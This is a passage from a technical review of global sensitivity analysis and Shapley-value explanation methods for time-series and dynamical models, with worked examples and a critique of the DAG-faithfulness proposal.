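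All three are correct. B has a larger share of the accumulated total than of the curve because its small offset persists and adds up over time. The integral of f from 0 to 5 is about 0.99 A + 0.5 B. For a river, the pointwise index would suit a question about the level on a given day, and the index of the integral would suit a question about how much water reached the reservoir.

Alexanderian and colleagues describe the generalised index as "history aware", but their formula uses only the variance at each separate time. The index therefore solves the yardstick problem but still treats each time separately. If B's effect were +0.1 until t = 2.5 and −0.1 afterwards, its generalised index would still be 9 per cent, but its share of the time integral would drop from 20 per cent to zero. *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Spatial Sets* (2026) makes the same criticism for outputs that vary over space,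 and compares the generalised index with one based on a different measure of statistical dependence.

Langbein and colleagues include the missing information by using the covariance between outputs at different times. Without it, their aggregated index reverts to a ratio of summed variances. But including it isn't always an improvement. Integrating the covariance over both times gives the variance of the output's time integral, in which the two halves of B's reversed effect cancel. This suits someone studying the total, but not someone studying the curve's shape.

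### Fixing the unimportant inputs

Modellers often use sensitivity indices to decide which inputs they can hold constant. Alexanderian and colleagues prove a result about how much this costs. Let f̄ be the reduced model, with a group of inputs fixed at chosen values, and define its relative error as

ε = ½ ∫₀ᵀ E[(f − f̄)²] dt / ∫₀ᵀ D(t) dt

If the analyst draws the fixed values at random from the inputs' distributions, the average of ε equals the group's total generalised index, which includes the group's interactions with the other inputs. Because ε cannot be negative, Markov's inequality limits how often it can be much larger than its average. For example, if the total index is 1 per cent, the chance that ε reaches 10 per cent is at most one in ten.

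In the example, fixing B at its mean of zero gives an error of 4.5 per cent, half of B's index, because the mean is a better place to fix an input than a random value. However, the guarantee applies only to the period as a whole. At t = 5 the reduced model loses 99.5 per cent of the variance, so it would badly understate the uncertainty of a forecast for that time.

Alexanderian and colleagues tested this in practice on a cholera model. The model simulates 10,000 people over 250 weeks, starting with one infected person. People catch the disease by drinking contaminated water, and infected people shed highly infectious bacteria back into the water. The bacteria later become less infectious and die. Eight parameters vary by up to 10 per cent around their usual values, and the output is the number of infected people over time.

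Near the end of the run, the pointwise indices rank the birth and death rate as important. By then the variance of the number infected is at most of order 1, compared with about 100,000 during the epidemic, when births and deaths hardly matter. The generalised index ranks this parameter as unimportant. The four it ranks as important are the rate at which people drink the highly infectious bacteria, the concentration at which drinking causes disease half the time, the shedding rate and the recovery rate.

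They then built two reduced models. One let only those four parameters vary, and the other only the two chosen using the pointwise index at week 250, the birth and death rate and the recovery rate. They ran each model 10,000 times and compared its range of outcomes with that of the full model. The four-parameter model reproduced the range well over the whole period, while the two-parameter model did so only as the epidemic settled towards equilibrium. The comparison isn't quite even, since one model had twice as many free parameters, but the smaller model failed during the outbreak, as one would expect from indices calculated at week 250.

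### Short disturbances

An average over a long period can hide an input that matters only briefly. Randall, Randolph and colleagues (2020), in *Global sensitivity analysis informed model reduction and selection*, encountered this problem in a model of the Valsalva manoeuvre, a clinical test in which a person breathes out hard against a closed airway for about 15 seconds. Blood pressure changes sharply, and the nervous system adjusts the heart rate in response. Their model takes blood pressure and chest pressure as inputs and predicts heart rate. They analysed 23 of its 25 parameters. The output was the relative difference between the predicted heart rate and that of a healthy 21-year-old woman.

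They introduced the limited-memory index, which integrates only over a recent window of length Δ:

Lᵢ(t) = ∫ Dᵢ(τ) w(τ) dτ / ∫ D(τ) w(τ) dτ, with both integrals running from t − Δ to t

The weight w can favour the most recent moments. A very short window gives almost the pointwise index, and a window that reaches back to the start gives the generalised index. In the example above, B's share at t = 3 is 80 per cent pointwise, 23 per cent over the last two time units with equal weights, and 6 per cent since the start.

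Randall and colleagues chose a 15-second window to match the manoeuvre. The pointwise indices fluctuated too rapidly to be of much use, and the generalised ones smoothed out the manoeuvre's effects. The team called a parameter noninfluential if its total index stayed below 0.001 throughout. By this standard, seven parameters were noninfluential under the generalised index but only five under the limited-memory index. The two that differed were the time scale of one nerve signal and the steepness of the pressure sensors' response. Both gained influence during the breath hold, which is the event the model describes, so an analyst relying on the generalised index would have fixed two parameters that matter.

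One of the five shows the risk of using small indices to simplify a model. The parameter B in this model (unrelated to the B above) sets how much the predicted response relies on pressure sensors in the carotid arteries of the neck and how much on those in the aorta. Its index was negligible, which suggested that one set of sensors might be enough. Randall and colleagues tested this by setting B to 0 and then to 1, refitting the remaining parameters each time. The fitting error rose by about 7 per cent in both cases, and the model with both sets scored much better on two standard criteria for comparing models. The predicted nerve signals, which are hard to measure, also moved further from those of the original model.

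The two results are compatible. The index compares B with other parameters that vary over wide ranges, some by 50 per cent in either direction, so B can account for a tiny share of a very large variance. The model comparison measures how well each version fits after calibration has removed most of that variance. A small index supports fixing a parameter at a sensible value, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism behind it is unnecessary.

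The rise of an index during an event also shows when the output responds, not when the cause acted. If a factory releases an unknown amount of dye at noon and the river takes three hours to carry it to a sensor, the index of the release is zero at the sensor until three o'clock. The Valsalva model has a three-second delay in one of its nerve pathways, so the same caution applies there, though the delay is shorter.

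The length of the window is still a matter of judgement, and Randall and colleagues recommend choosing it based on the features of the system. In their case, the length made a difference, but the shape of the weights made little. *Sensitivity-driven Personalization of a Glucoregulatory Model for Digital Twin Therapeutics* (2026) adapts the method to a model of blood glucose in type 1 diabetes and normalises the indices over the prediction horizon to make differences between parameters easier to interpret.

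### Reducing curves to a few shapes

A curve with a thousand time steps rarely has a thousand independent ways to vary. The Karhunen–Loève expansion finds the few shapes that account for most of the variation:

f(t, X) ≈ f₀(t) + c₁(X) e₁(t) + … + c_K(X) e_K(t)

Here f₀ is the average curve, each eⱼ is a fixed shape called a mode, and each coefficient cⱼ is a single number that depends on the inputs. To find the modes, the analyst runs the model on a sample of inputs, subtracts the average curve and computes the covariance between every pair of times. The modes are the eigenvectors of this covariance matrix, and each eigenvalue λⱼ is the variance of the corresponding coefficient. Projecting each simulated curve onto a mode gives that run's coefficient.

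Each coefficient has an ordinary Sobol index. Alexanderian and colleagues prove that the generalised index can be computed from the coefficients alone:

Gᵢ = Σⱼ Var(E[cⱼ | Xᵢ]) / Σⱼ λⱼ

It is an average of the coefficients' indices, weighted by each mode's variance. This saves a great deal of computation. For the oscillator, eight modes and 150 runs gave nearly the same indices as direct sampling with 100,000 runs. *Time-dependent global sensitivity analysis of the Doyle-Fuller-Newman model* (2025) uses the same approach for a battery model.

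The modes do not generally correspond to individual inputs. The example A e^(−t) + 0.1 B has exactly two modes over the period from 0 to 5. The first carries 94.7 per cent of the variance, and B accounts for 4.3 per cent of that mode's variance. The second carries the remaining 5.3 per cent, nearly all of it from B. The average of B's shares, weighted by the variance of each mode, is 9 per cent, which is B's share of the total variance. Keeping only the first mode, which might seem reasonable because it carries most of the variance, would lose more than half of B's influence. Accurately reconstructed curves therefore do not guarantee accurate indices, especially for the weaker inputs.

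### Inputs that are themselves processes

So far the inputs have been fixed numbers, but rainfall, air temperature and blood pressure are series. One option is to treat a whole series as a single input. *Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs* (2008) develops Sobol indices that do this for models with both a random function and ordinary parameters as inputs. In the leaky tank with equally uncertain inputs, the three hourly inflows accounted for 22, 27 and 33 per cent of the variance in the level at hour 3. Treated as a single input, they account for 82 per cent, and the starting level accounts for the other 18.

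Grandjacques, Janon and colleagues (2014), in *Pick and freeze estimation of sensitivity indices*, define an index for an input series X that may depend on the other input series Z:

S(t) = Var( E[Y(t) | X(0), …, X(t)] ) / Var(Y(t))

The condition includes the entire past of X because X may take time to affect the output. Grandjacques and colleagues call this the memory of the system. In a tank that has been running for a long time with independent inflows, the latest hour's inflow explains only 19 per cent of the variance in the level. The last ten hours explain 88 per cent, and the last twenty explain 98.5 per cent. An index that used only the present inflow would make the inflow look unimportant.

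The "pick and freeze" method estimates the index by running the model twice with the same values of X and fresh random values of the other inputs, Z. The covariance between the two outputs is the variance due to X, but only if Z is independent of X. For Gaussian processes, Grandjacques and colleagues handle dependent inputs by splitting Z into the part that X predicts and a remainder that is independent of X. They freeze the predicted part along with X and redraw only the remainder.

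As a result, X's index includes whatever can be inferred about Z from X. Suppose the output is the sum of two quantities with equal variance and a correlation of 0.5. Either one alone accounts for 75 per cent of the output's variance, so the two indices add up to 150 per cent. Both figures are correct, but they can't be read as shares of a whole. Shapley values are one way to divide the overlap.

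Grandjacques and colleagues applied the index to the summer temperature of an empty classroom, using hourly measurements from outdoors and the surrounding rooms. The indices took about 20 time steps to settle because the building warms and cools slowly. The temperatures outdoors and in the space above had the most influence. The corridor was also important, even though the random variation specific to it was very small. Grandjacques and colleagues explain that the corridor is the coldest of the rooms and so cools the classroom. That is plausible, but the corridor would also score highly if its temperature only carried information about the weather. The index can't distinguish these explanations, and only the first implies that heating the corridor would warm the classroom.

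Most of the other studies avoid the difficulty by assuming that the parameters are independent. Alexanderian and colleagues leave correlated parameters to future work. Randall and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be unreasonable for their model, in which many parameters describe parts of the same nervous system.

### Explaining a surrogate in place of the simulator

Randall and colleagues ran their heart-rate model at least 25,000 times for each analysis and up to 2.5 million times to check the results. That many runs is impossible with a slow simulator, so engineers train a surrogate on a modest number of runs and compute the indices from it. For the cholera model, about 600 runs were enough to fit polynomials that gave accurate generalised indices. *Structured Neural Chaos* (2026) uses a neural network for the same purpose.

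Replacing the simulator with a surrogate adds error to the sensitivity indices. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) separates this error from the error due to a limited number of samples. Running the surrogate more often reduces only the sampling error, so an index with a very narrow confidence interval may still be a poor estimate of the simulator's index.

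Palar and colleagues describe several ways to explain a surrogate whose output varies over time. The easiest is to explain a summary number, such as the curve's average or peak, but the result depends on the summary chosen: the same input had a share of 99.5 per cent with one and 20 per cent with another. Another is to explain the coefficients of a few modes. This keeps the shape of the response, but readers must know what each mode looks like to understand a statement about its coefficient. Autoencoders, neural networks that learn a compressed description of the curves, can replace modes, but Palar and colleagues warn that they may be harder to interpret.

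Another approach is to recover equations from the data first. Calapristi, Patane and colleagues (2024) did this for the Narendra–Li system, a standard test problem in which a simple nonlinear rule produces complicated behaviour, in *Interpretability analysis of Symbolic Regression models for dynamical systems*. According to Palar and colleagues, the 2024 study used genetic programming, which repeatedly combines and selects candidate formulas, to identify the dynamics, and then applied SHAP to explain the resulting model.

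SHAP can be useful even when the equations are known, because known equations can be as hard to grasp as those of the Lorenz system. A SHAP value also has a sign, which indicates whether an input raised or lowered the output in a particular run. Sobol indices are shares of variance and don't show direction, so replacing A by −A in the example reverses every effect of A but leaves all its Sobol indices unchanged. If the identified equation is a one-step rule, the analyst has to apply SHAP to its rollout to capture mediated effects.

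#### How errors build up

Rollouts also magnify a surrogate's mistakes. Suppose a surrogate of the leaky tank has learned a retained fraction of 0.91 instead of 0.9. With a steady inflow of one litre an hour, the real tank settles at 10 litres. From that level, the surrogate predicts 10.1 litres for the next hour, an error of 1 per cent, which is small enough to pass many tests. If it runs on its own predictions, it settles at 11.1 litres, which is 11 per cent too high. The error is larger still in the explanation, here the derivative of the settled level with respect to the retained fraction, which is 100 in the real tank and 123 in the surrogate, a difference of 23 per cent.

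Palar and colleagues therefore treat explanations of long-term behaviour as especially delicate, and recommend pairing them with validation and uncertainty estimates. A surrogate that maps parameters directly to a whole curve does not feed its errors back into itself, so they need not grow in this way. It can still be inaccurate late in the run, where the curve's dependence on the parameters is often more complicated. In a chaotic system, knowing one parameter is almost no help in predicting the state at a distant time, so the first-order indices should fall towards zero while the total indices rise towards one. A surrogate is unlikely to learn such a relationship, so long-time averages are again the better target.

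#### Agent-based models

Agent-based models simulate many individuals, such as commuters or people who may infect one another, each following rules of behaviour. These models have no overall equation, but Palar and colleagues include them in the same framework, since a surrogate needs only pairs of inputs and outputs. Agent-based models often involve chance, though, so two runs with identical parameters can give different curves.

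Analysts can average many runs for each setting before fitting the surrogate, but the indices then describe the average epidemic. If chance causes half of the variance between single runs, the parameters account for the other half. After averaging 50 runs per setting, the parameters account for 98 per cent of the variance between the averages, a figure that is misleading for anyone facing a single epidemic. The average may not resemble any possible outcome. If half of the simulated outbreaks die out and half infect most of the town, the average curve shows a moderate epidemic that never occurs.

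#### Neural differential equations

A neural differential equation is a surrogate in which a neural network gives the rate of change of the state, and a numerical solver turns these rates into a trajectory. Some researchers have explained such models with SHAP, including in a study that predicted cancer patients' survival from tumour growth. *XNODE* (Coelho, Pires da Costa and Ferrás, 2025) instead uses plots that mathematicians have long used to study differential equations: each variable over time, the variables against one another, and the vector field, in which arrows show which way the model would move from each possible state.

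They tried this on three simulated systems. For an electrical circuit, the plots of the learned and true models agreed. For a predator-prey population, the learned model was plainly wrong, as its high training error suggested. The third system was a chemical reaction in which substances A and B turn into C and D, and C slowly turns back into B. The learned model's mean squared error was only 0.000028, and its curves over time looked right, but its plot of B against C differed from the true one, and the vector fields differed markedly.

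Coelho and colleagues conclude that a low training error does not show that a model has learned the dynamics. In their case, the reason may be that they trained the network on a single trajectory, which starts from one unit each of A and B. The error of 0.000028 corresponds to about 0.005 units, so the model must be nearly right along that trajectory. But the arrows in the plots also cover states far from it. One plot varies B and C while holding A at 1 and D at 0. The real reaction has those values of A and D only at the start, when B is 1 and C is 0, so most of the plot shows the network extrapolating beyond its training data.

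The discrepancy still matters if someone plans to start the reaction with other amounts. In the true equations, the sum of B and C never changes, so a chemist could test whether a learned model keeps this sum constant from many starting points. Drawing the whole vector field is practical only for a few variables. For larger systems, Coelho and colleagues suggest plotting two or three variables or combinations at a time, which requires choosing what to hold fixed and checking whether the real system ever reaches those states.

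## Sharing credit among time steps that depend on one another

The Sobol indices of correlated inputs overlap and can add up to more than 100 per cent. Shapley values always add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, so they have to divide the overlap, and researchers disagree about how. Neighbouring values in a time series are so strongly correlated that the choice of method can move most of the credit from one time step to another.

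### One forecast, three divisions

Let x₁ and x₂ be how many degrees warmer than usual a room is at one and two o'clock. The room keeps most of its warmth, so x₂ = 0.8x₁ + noise, where x₁ and the noise both average zero. A simple forecaster predicts that the room will be as warm at three o'clock as at two, so f(x₁, x₂) = x₂. One day both readings are 2, so the forecast is 2 degrees above its average.

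The value v(S) is the expected forecast given the readings in S. It is 0 when neither reading is known and 2 when x₂ is known, whether or not x₁ is. The disagreement is about v({x₁}) and the orders in which an analyst may reveal the readings.

- *Interventional* Shapley values fill in the missing x₂ from its overall distribution, whatever x₁ was. The average is 0, so x₁ adds nothing in either order and x₂ adds 2.
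- *Conditional* Shapley values fill in x₂ from the values that occur when x₁ is 2, which average 1.6. If x₁ comes first, it adds 1.6 and x₂ adds 0.4. If x₂ comes first, it adds 2 and x₁ adds nothing. The averages over the two orders are 0.8 and 1.2.
- *Asymmetric* Shapley values use the same 1.6 but allow only the order that respects time, which gives 1.6 and 0.4.

| Shapley value | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Question it answers |
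|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 2 | Which readings does the formula use? |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 1.2 | How much does each reading reveal about the forecast, averaged over both orders? |
| Asymmetric | 1.6 | 0.4 | How much does each reading add to what the earlier ones had already revealed? |

An engineer needs the interventional values to find out whether a broken sensor at one o'clock would spoil the forecast, and the asymmetric values to find out how early the forecast could be predicted. Here, the asymmetric values show that 1.6 of the 2 degrees were already predictable at one o'clock. The conditional values are harder to use because their average includes an order in which the later reading arrives first.

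Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) introduced the time-ordered version in *Asymmetric Shapley values*. They dropped the symmetry axiom, which requires equal credit for inputs that carry identical information, and kept the others. In one test, they used a recurrent network that detects epileptic seizures from one second of brain recordings, or 178 time steps. Ordinary Shapley values were spread over the whole second, while the asymmetric values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps. They also trained a separate network for each t on only the first t steps, and the running total of the asymmetric values closely followed those networks' accuracy.

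The first 25 steps are therefore nearly enough to recognise a seizure, but this does not show that the start of the recording is more informative than the rest. Most seizures last 30 to 120 seconds and each recording is an arbitrary snapshot, so revealing the steps in reverse would presumably give the credit to the last steps instead. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of asymmetry, because the ordinary values were interventional and the asymmetric ones conditional.

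### Causal Shapley values

Conditioning also works backward in time. Suppose a model returns the first reading, f = x₁, and the two readings have equal variance. A reading of 2 at two o'clock then suggests a reading of 1.6 at one o'clock. Conditional Shapley values therefore give x₂ a credit of 0.8, even though the model doesn't use x₂ and a later temperature cannot affect an earlier one.

*Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by defining v(S) through a hypothetical intervention in the real process, which sets the readings in S to their observed values and lets the process generate the rest. Setting the temperature at two o'clock does not change it at one, so x₂ gets no credit for f = x₁. For the original forecaster, f = x₂, warming the room at one o'clock also warms it at two. The causal values are therefore 0.8 and 1.2, the same as the conditional ones.

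Now suppose that the readings come from two separate rooms, which are warm together only because the sun heats both. The causal values become 0 and 2, while the conditional values stay at 0.8 and 1.2 because the data look the same. Following time order does not solve this problem, because an analyst who reveals the earlier reading first would still give it 1.6, even though heating the first room would not affect the second.

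Heskes and colleagues also divide each credit into a direct and a mediated part. The direct part is the change in the expected output when the input is set to its actual value and the distribution of the unrevealed inputs stays the same. The mediated part is the further change when that distribution shifts in response to the input. In the single room, all of x₁'s 0.8 is mediated and all of x₂'s 1.2 is direct. Interventional values contain only direct effects, so an early cause that acts entirely through later values receives no credit.

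In a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., three kinds of Shapley values gave different explanations for two days in 2012 with temperatures of about 13 °C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October and 6,241 for 3 December. Interventional values explained both predictions mainly by temperature, while asymmetric values emphasised the season. Symmetric causal values credited both temperature and season, which Heskes and colleagues find the most natural, since 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. They cite some psychological theories that favour averaging over scenarios and others that favour blaming the root cause, and they leave the choice between these approaches to user studies.

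Asymmetric values are also weak when inputs matter only in combination. Suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent coin flips differ and 0 otherwise. When they differ, the output is 0.5 above average, and symmetric values give each flip 0.25. Asymmetric values in time order give the first flip 0 and the second 0.5, because the first flip alone does not change the odds that the two differ. Heskes and colleagues call this an instability, since merely declaring an order between two unrelated inputs changes the result. Likewise, if a patient monitor sounds an alarm after two abnormal readings in a row, a time-ordered explanation would give more credit to the second reading.

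Causal values also require knowledge that the data do not contain. The package described in *shapr* (2025) computes conditional, asymmetric and causal values, but for causal values the user must supply at least a partial causal order and state which groups of inputs share a hidden cause. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) applied causal Shapley values to a synthetic time series and found that isolating the direct effects took considerable extra analysis.

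### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have disagreed over whether to use interventional or conditional values since SHAP became popular. Interventional values are also called "marginal" or "off-manifold", and conditional values "observational" or "on-manifold". Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Lundberg and Lee's original, conditional definition gives the wrong quantity and that their shortcut of assuming independence gives the right one. In Janzing and colleagues' view, an explanation of an algorithm should describe what happens when its inputs change, and anyone can change one input without the others, however closely the real quantities are linked. In their example, a model uses only one of two identical binary inputs, but conditional values give half the credit to the unused one.

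Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional Shapley values in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. If inputs obey exact relationships, an analyst can rewrite a model in many ways that agree on all real data but differ elsewhere. Interventional values differ between these versions, which lets a developer hide what a model relies on. The team trained a network to predict income, then adjusted it to suppress its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5 per cent of the data, but its interventional value for sex was zero. The two networks had similar conditional values.

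A second experiment used generated data with 20 features that normally move together, and outliers in which five of them broke the pattern. The detector was perfectly accurate. Interventional values failed to rank those five features highest for about a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise, and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values made far fewer errors. The interventional calculation splices together values from different cases, which itself creates outliers. Interventional values can be defended as showing how the detector really responds to spliced inputs, but this is little help to someone asking why it flagged a particular case.

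Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values depends on the application, and they give one experiment in favor of each. For a bank's loan model, they ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, set the highest-ranked ones to their averages and measured how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much further with interventional rankings. For drug response, they simulated an outcome that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group. Conditional rankings recovered more of the 40 genes.

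The loan result follows almost directly from the formula for interventional values in a linear model. With coefficients βᵢ and input averages μᵢ, the value for input i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), which is exactly the change that comes from setting that input to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without affecting the rest. In the gene experiment, Chen and colleagues found that they could instead keep interventional values and switch to a model that spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. The experiments support their distinction between the two purposes but do not show which method works better when the purpose is unclear.

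*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (Yeh, Lee and colleagues, 2022) shows that manipulating a model where data are rare can distort conditional values as well. Conditional values are also difficult to estimate. The simplest method averages the predictions for recorded cases that match the known inputs, but with continuous measurements the only exact match is usually the case being explained. In the room example, this would make v({x₁}) equal to 2 and split the credit equally, 1 and 1, whatever the real relationship. Yeh and colleagues propose a compromise based on both the model's output and how common the inputs are, and prove that it is the only method satisfying their own axioms.

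Conditioning can also produce credit that readers misinterpret. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) gives the example of a blood glucose test taken after breakfast. The reading is 85, plus 0.4 for each gram of carbohydrate eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 125 is typical of a diabetic who ate nothing, but also of a healthy person who ate 100 grams. For a given reading, a larger breakfast therefore makes diabetes less likely. Conditional values give carbohydrates negative credit as a result, which readers could take to mean that carbohydrates protect against diabetes. Martin and Haufe's version intervenes on the other inputs instead of conditioning on them, and gives breakfast no credit. This is right for someone studying the causes of diabetes. But an accurate diagnostic model has to use breakfast to interpret the reading, so the negative credit correctly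 describes how such a model works.

Researchers still differ on whether to use conditional or interventional values. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) uses conditional values but describes the choice as unsettled, while *TempShap* (2026), a method for explaining time-series forecasts, uses interventional values in its main analysis. People may also prefer the less realistic option. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated as clearest a version that draws every missing input separately, which in a time series would fill the gaps with values that jump about from one step to the next. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the two kinds of value as answers to different questions. This is the most convincing view of the room example, because no experiment could show that 0 or 0.8 is the true credit for x₁ without first specifying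 the question.

### DAG-faithfulness

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* proposes one correct answer for forecasting models. Its *model dependency graph* has an arrow from an input to a forecast if the two remain statistically dependent once an analyst knows all the other inputs and all the other forecasts. The arrows never form a loop, which makes the graph a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. An explanation is *DAG-faithful* if its own graph, which contains an arrow wherever a score exceeds some threshold, implies exactly the same conditional independences. The paper claims that this reduces to two conditions:

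1. *On-manifold evaluation*: two models that agree on all inputs that can occur must receive the same explanation.
2. *Conditional separation*: an input gets zero credit if, given the remaining inputs, it is independent of the forecast.

Conditional Shapley values meet the first condition but not the second, since x₁ gets 0.8 for a forecast that depends on it only through x₂. The paper tests other methods on two scenarios with three small models, where β, γ and δ are nonzero constants. In Scenario I, x₂ = δx₁ + noise, as in the room. The model f₁ = βx₂ does not include x₁, while f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁ uses it directly. In Scenario II there is no noise, so x₂ always equals δx₁. The model f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁) has a different formula from f₁, but its second term is always zero on real data.

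The paper's tables give the following average scores for x₁. By the paper's standard, these scores should be zero for f₁ and f₃ and positive for f₂. KernelSHAP is the general-purpose version of SHAP. TimeSHAP, ShapTime, TS-MULE, FIT, WinIT and Dynamask are methods for time series.

| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| ShapTime | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
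| TS-MULE | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Saliency and SmoothGrad | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Integrated gradients and a temporal variant | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

Only Dynamask gets all three right, and only because any score above zero counts as an arrow. The same rule makes TS-MULE's score of 0.01 for f₁ an error.

#### What the proofs cover

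The paper proves less than its title suggests. Its first proof concerns the average size of E[f | x₁] − E[f], a score that conditions only on x₁. This score is proportional to |βδ| for f₁ and to |βδ + γ| for f₂, so it is the same for both models when γ = −2βδ. With β = 1 and δ = 0.8, the two models are x₂ and x₂ − 1.6x₁. The scores differ for most other values of γ, and a signed score would distinguish the models even in this case. The model x₂ − 0.8x₁ is a better example because the direct and mediated effects of x₁ cancel exactly, so the score is zero even though the model uses x₁.

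The paper extends this result to SHAP, but its table contradicts the extension, where KernelSHAP gives x₁ zero for f₁ and 0.42 for f₂. Its theorem that SHAP is not DAG-faithful rests on the claim that both marginal (interventional) and conditional SHAP credit x₁ in a chain like the room's. Conditional SHAP does, but interventional SHAP gives x₁ no credit because the coefficient of x₁ is zero. A counterexample for interventional SHAP requires f₃, and therefore a process without noise.

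The second proof correctly shows that gradients differ between f₁ and f₃, but it contradicts the paper's remark that a nonzero average gradient is enough to establish an arrow. The evidence about the remaining methods is their scores on these two-input models. ShapTime's score of 1.27 for a model that ignores x₁ is a clear failure, but two-input models cannot show how often such errors occur in trained networks.

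#### Whether f₃ really ignores x₁

If β = 1, γ = 0.5 and δ = 0.8, then f₁ and f₃ both predict 1.6 when x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1.6. If the first sensor fails and reads 0, f₁ still predicts 1.6 but f₃ predicts 2.4. The nonzero scores for f₃ therefore reflect a real property of the function that an engineer checking its response to faulty sensors would want to know about. On-manifold evaluation requires an explanation to hide this difference between f₁ and f₃. This requirement is reasonable for someone who only wants to know how the model behaves on normal data, and it protects against developers who hide a dependence by rewriting the formula.

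The paper also suggests a check for real data. If an explanation shows no arrow from an input, changing that input while holding the rest fixed should not change the forecast. The explanation that the paper gives as correct for f₃ would fail this check.

The first condition constrains little when there is noise. Gaussian noise makes every combination of x₁ and x₂ possible, however unlikely, so two models that agree on all possible inputs are the same model. Interventional Shapley values then meet both conditions. But they may still depend heavily on combinations that almost never occur, the practical problem that Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues demonstrated.

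#### When no input gets credit

In Scenario II, conditional separation requires both readings to get zero credit, which the *Failures* paper does not mention. Since x₂ = δx₁, knowing either reading makes the other redundant, so each is independent of the forecast given the other. The paper still draws an arrow from x₂ to the forecast, contrary to its own definition. The forecast varies from day to day, and only the readings determine it, so no method that satisfies conditional separation here can also make its credits add up to the prediction, as Shapley values do.

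Even with noise, the definition can fail when there are several forecasts. Suppose the room's forecaster predicts x₂ for three o'clock and 0.8x₂ for four o'clock. Either forecast determines x₂ exactly. Since the definition holds the other forecast fixed, x₂ has no arrow to either. A rollout that computes each forecast from the one before can easily cause this. Conditioning only on the other inputs, as the second condition does, would avoid the problem.

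The two conditions also don't guarantee a useful explanation, since a method that always returns zero satisfies both. FIT and WinIT returned zero for x₁ in all three models, including the one that uses it directly. The paper calls FIT, WinIT and Dynamask the most promising starting point because they replace missing values with realistic ones, but we cannot tell from these results whether the FIT and WinIT zeros for the other two models reflect correct attribution or insensitivity to x₁.

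As a remedy, the paper proposes a *transition tensor*, a table with a separate score for each input variable, output variable and time lag. The tensor would help with many variables, but with one variable and two time steps it contains the same two numbers as an ordinary attribution. The paper does not settle how to calculate scores that are always DAG-faithful. *Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) approximates a forecaster by a process with limited memory and proves that nonzero scores then correspond exactly to direct effects if a faithfulness condition holds. Such conditions usually exclude exact cancellations and inputs that determine each other, which are the difficult cases here.

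Time steps are often closely dependent in practice, because successive readings of a slowly changing quantity become almost identical as the sampling rate rises. A temperature reading taken every second is nearly redundant given its neighbours, so a score for its direct effect depends on tiny deviations that may be measurement noise. Treating a whole minute of readings as one input avoids splitting credit among the seconds when the data are not enough to determine the split, but the resulting score does not show which second mattered.

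## Counterfactual trajectories and the limits on knowing them

Causal Shapley values average over many imagined interventions, whereas a counterfactual explanation describes a single imagined case. For a process that unfolds over time, an analyst can construct that case in two ways, and the two can lead to very different advice.

### Edited series and rerun trajectories

Suppose the leaky tank starts with 10 litres and nobody adds water. At hour 10 it holds 3.49 litres, and an alarm sounds because the level is above 3.

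An *edited series* changes recorded values directly. Lowering the last value by 0.49 litres silences the alarm and leaves the other ten values unchanged. But the tank held 3.87 litres at hour 9 and keeps nine-tenths of its contents each hour, so the edited series violates the tank's dynamics unless someone also removed about half a litre during the last hour.

A *rerun trajectory* is the result of changing a cause and letting the dynamics determine what follows. Starting with 8.6 litres also keeps the alarm silent, and it changes every later value, by 1.26 litres at hour 1 and by 0.49 litres at hour 10.

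An algorithm that searches for the smallest change to the recorded series will select the edit, which alters one value by 0.49 litres, over the rerun, which alters eleven values by 9.6 litres in total. But the rerun involves only one decision, to start with 1.4 litres less. The rest of the 9.6 litres follows from that decision, though the algorithm counts it as further changes. The edit is still a good test for an engineer who wants to find the alarm's threshold, but someone deciding how full to leave the tank next time needs the rerun.

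### Inferring the noise, changing the action, running forward

Rerunning the tank is easy because nothing in it is random. Now add a term e(t) for whatever the model leaves out, such as rain:

x(t+1) = 0.9 x(t) + u(t) + e(t)

Suppose a tank starts with 10 litres, nobody adds water, and the level an hour later is 9.4 litres. What would the level have been if the tank had started with 8? *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails* (Aalaila, Großmann et al., 2025) describes the standard three-step procedure for answering such questions.

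1. *Abduction*: infer the noise from what happened. The model without rain gives 9 litres, so e(0) was 0.4.
2. *Action*: change the cause, here by setting the start to 8.
3. *Prediction*: run the model forward with the inferred noise, which gives 7.2 + 0.4 = 7.6 litres.

A fresh simulation would draw new rain and give 7.2 litres on average. That average applies to tanks in general that start with 8 litres, while 7.6 litres applies to this tank in that hour. The procedure needs a *structural causal model*, which specifies how each value follows from its causes and noise.

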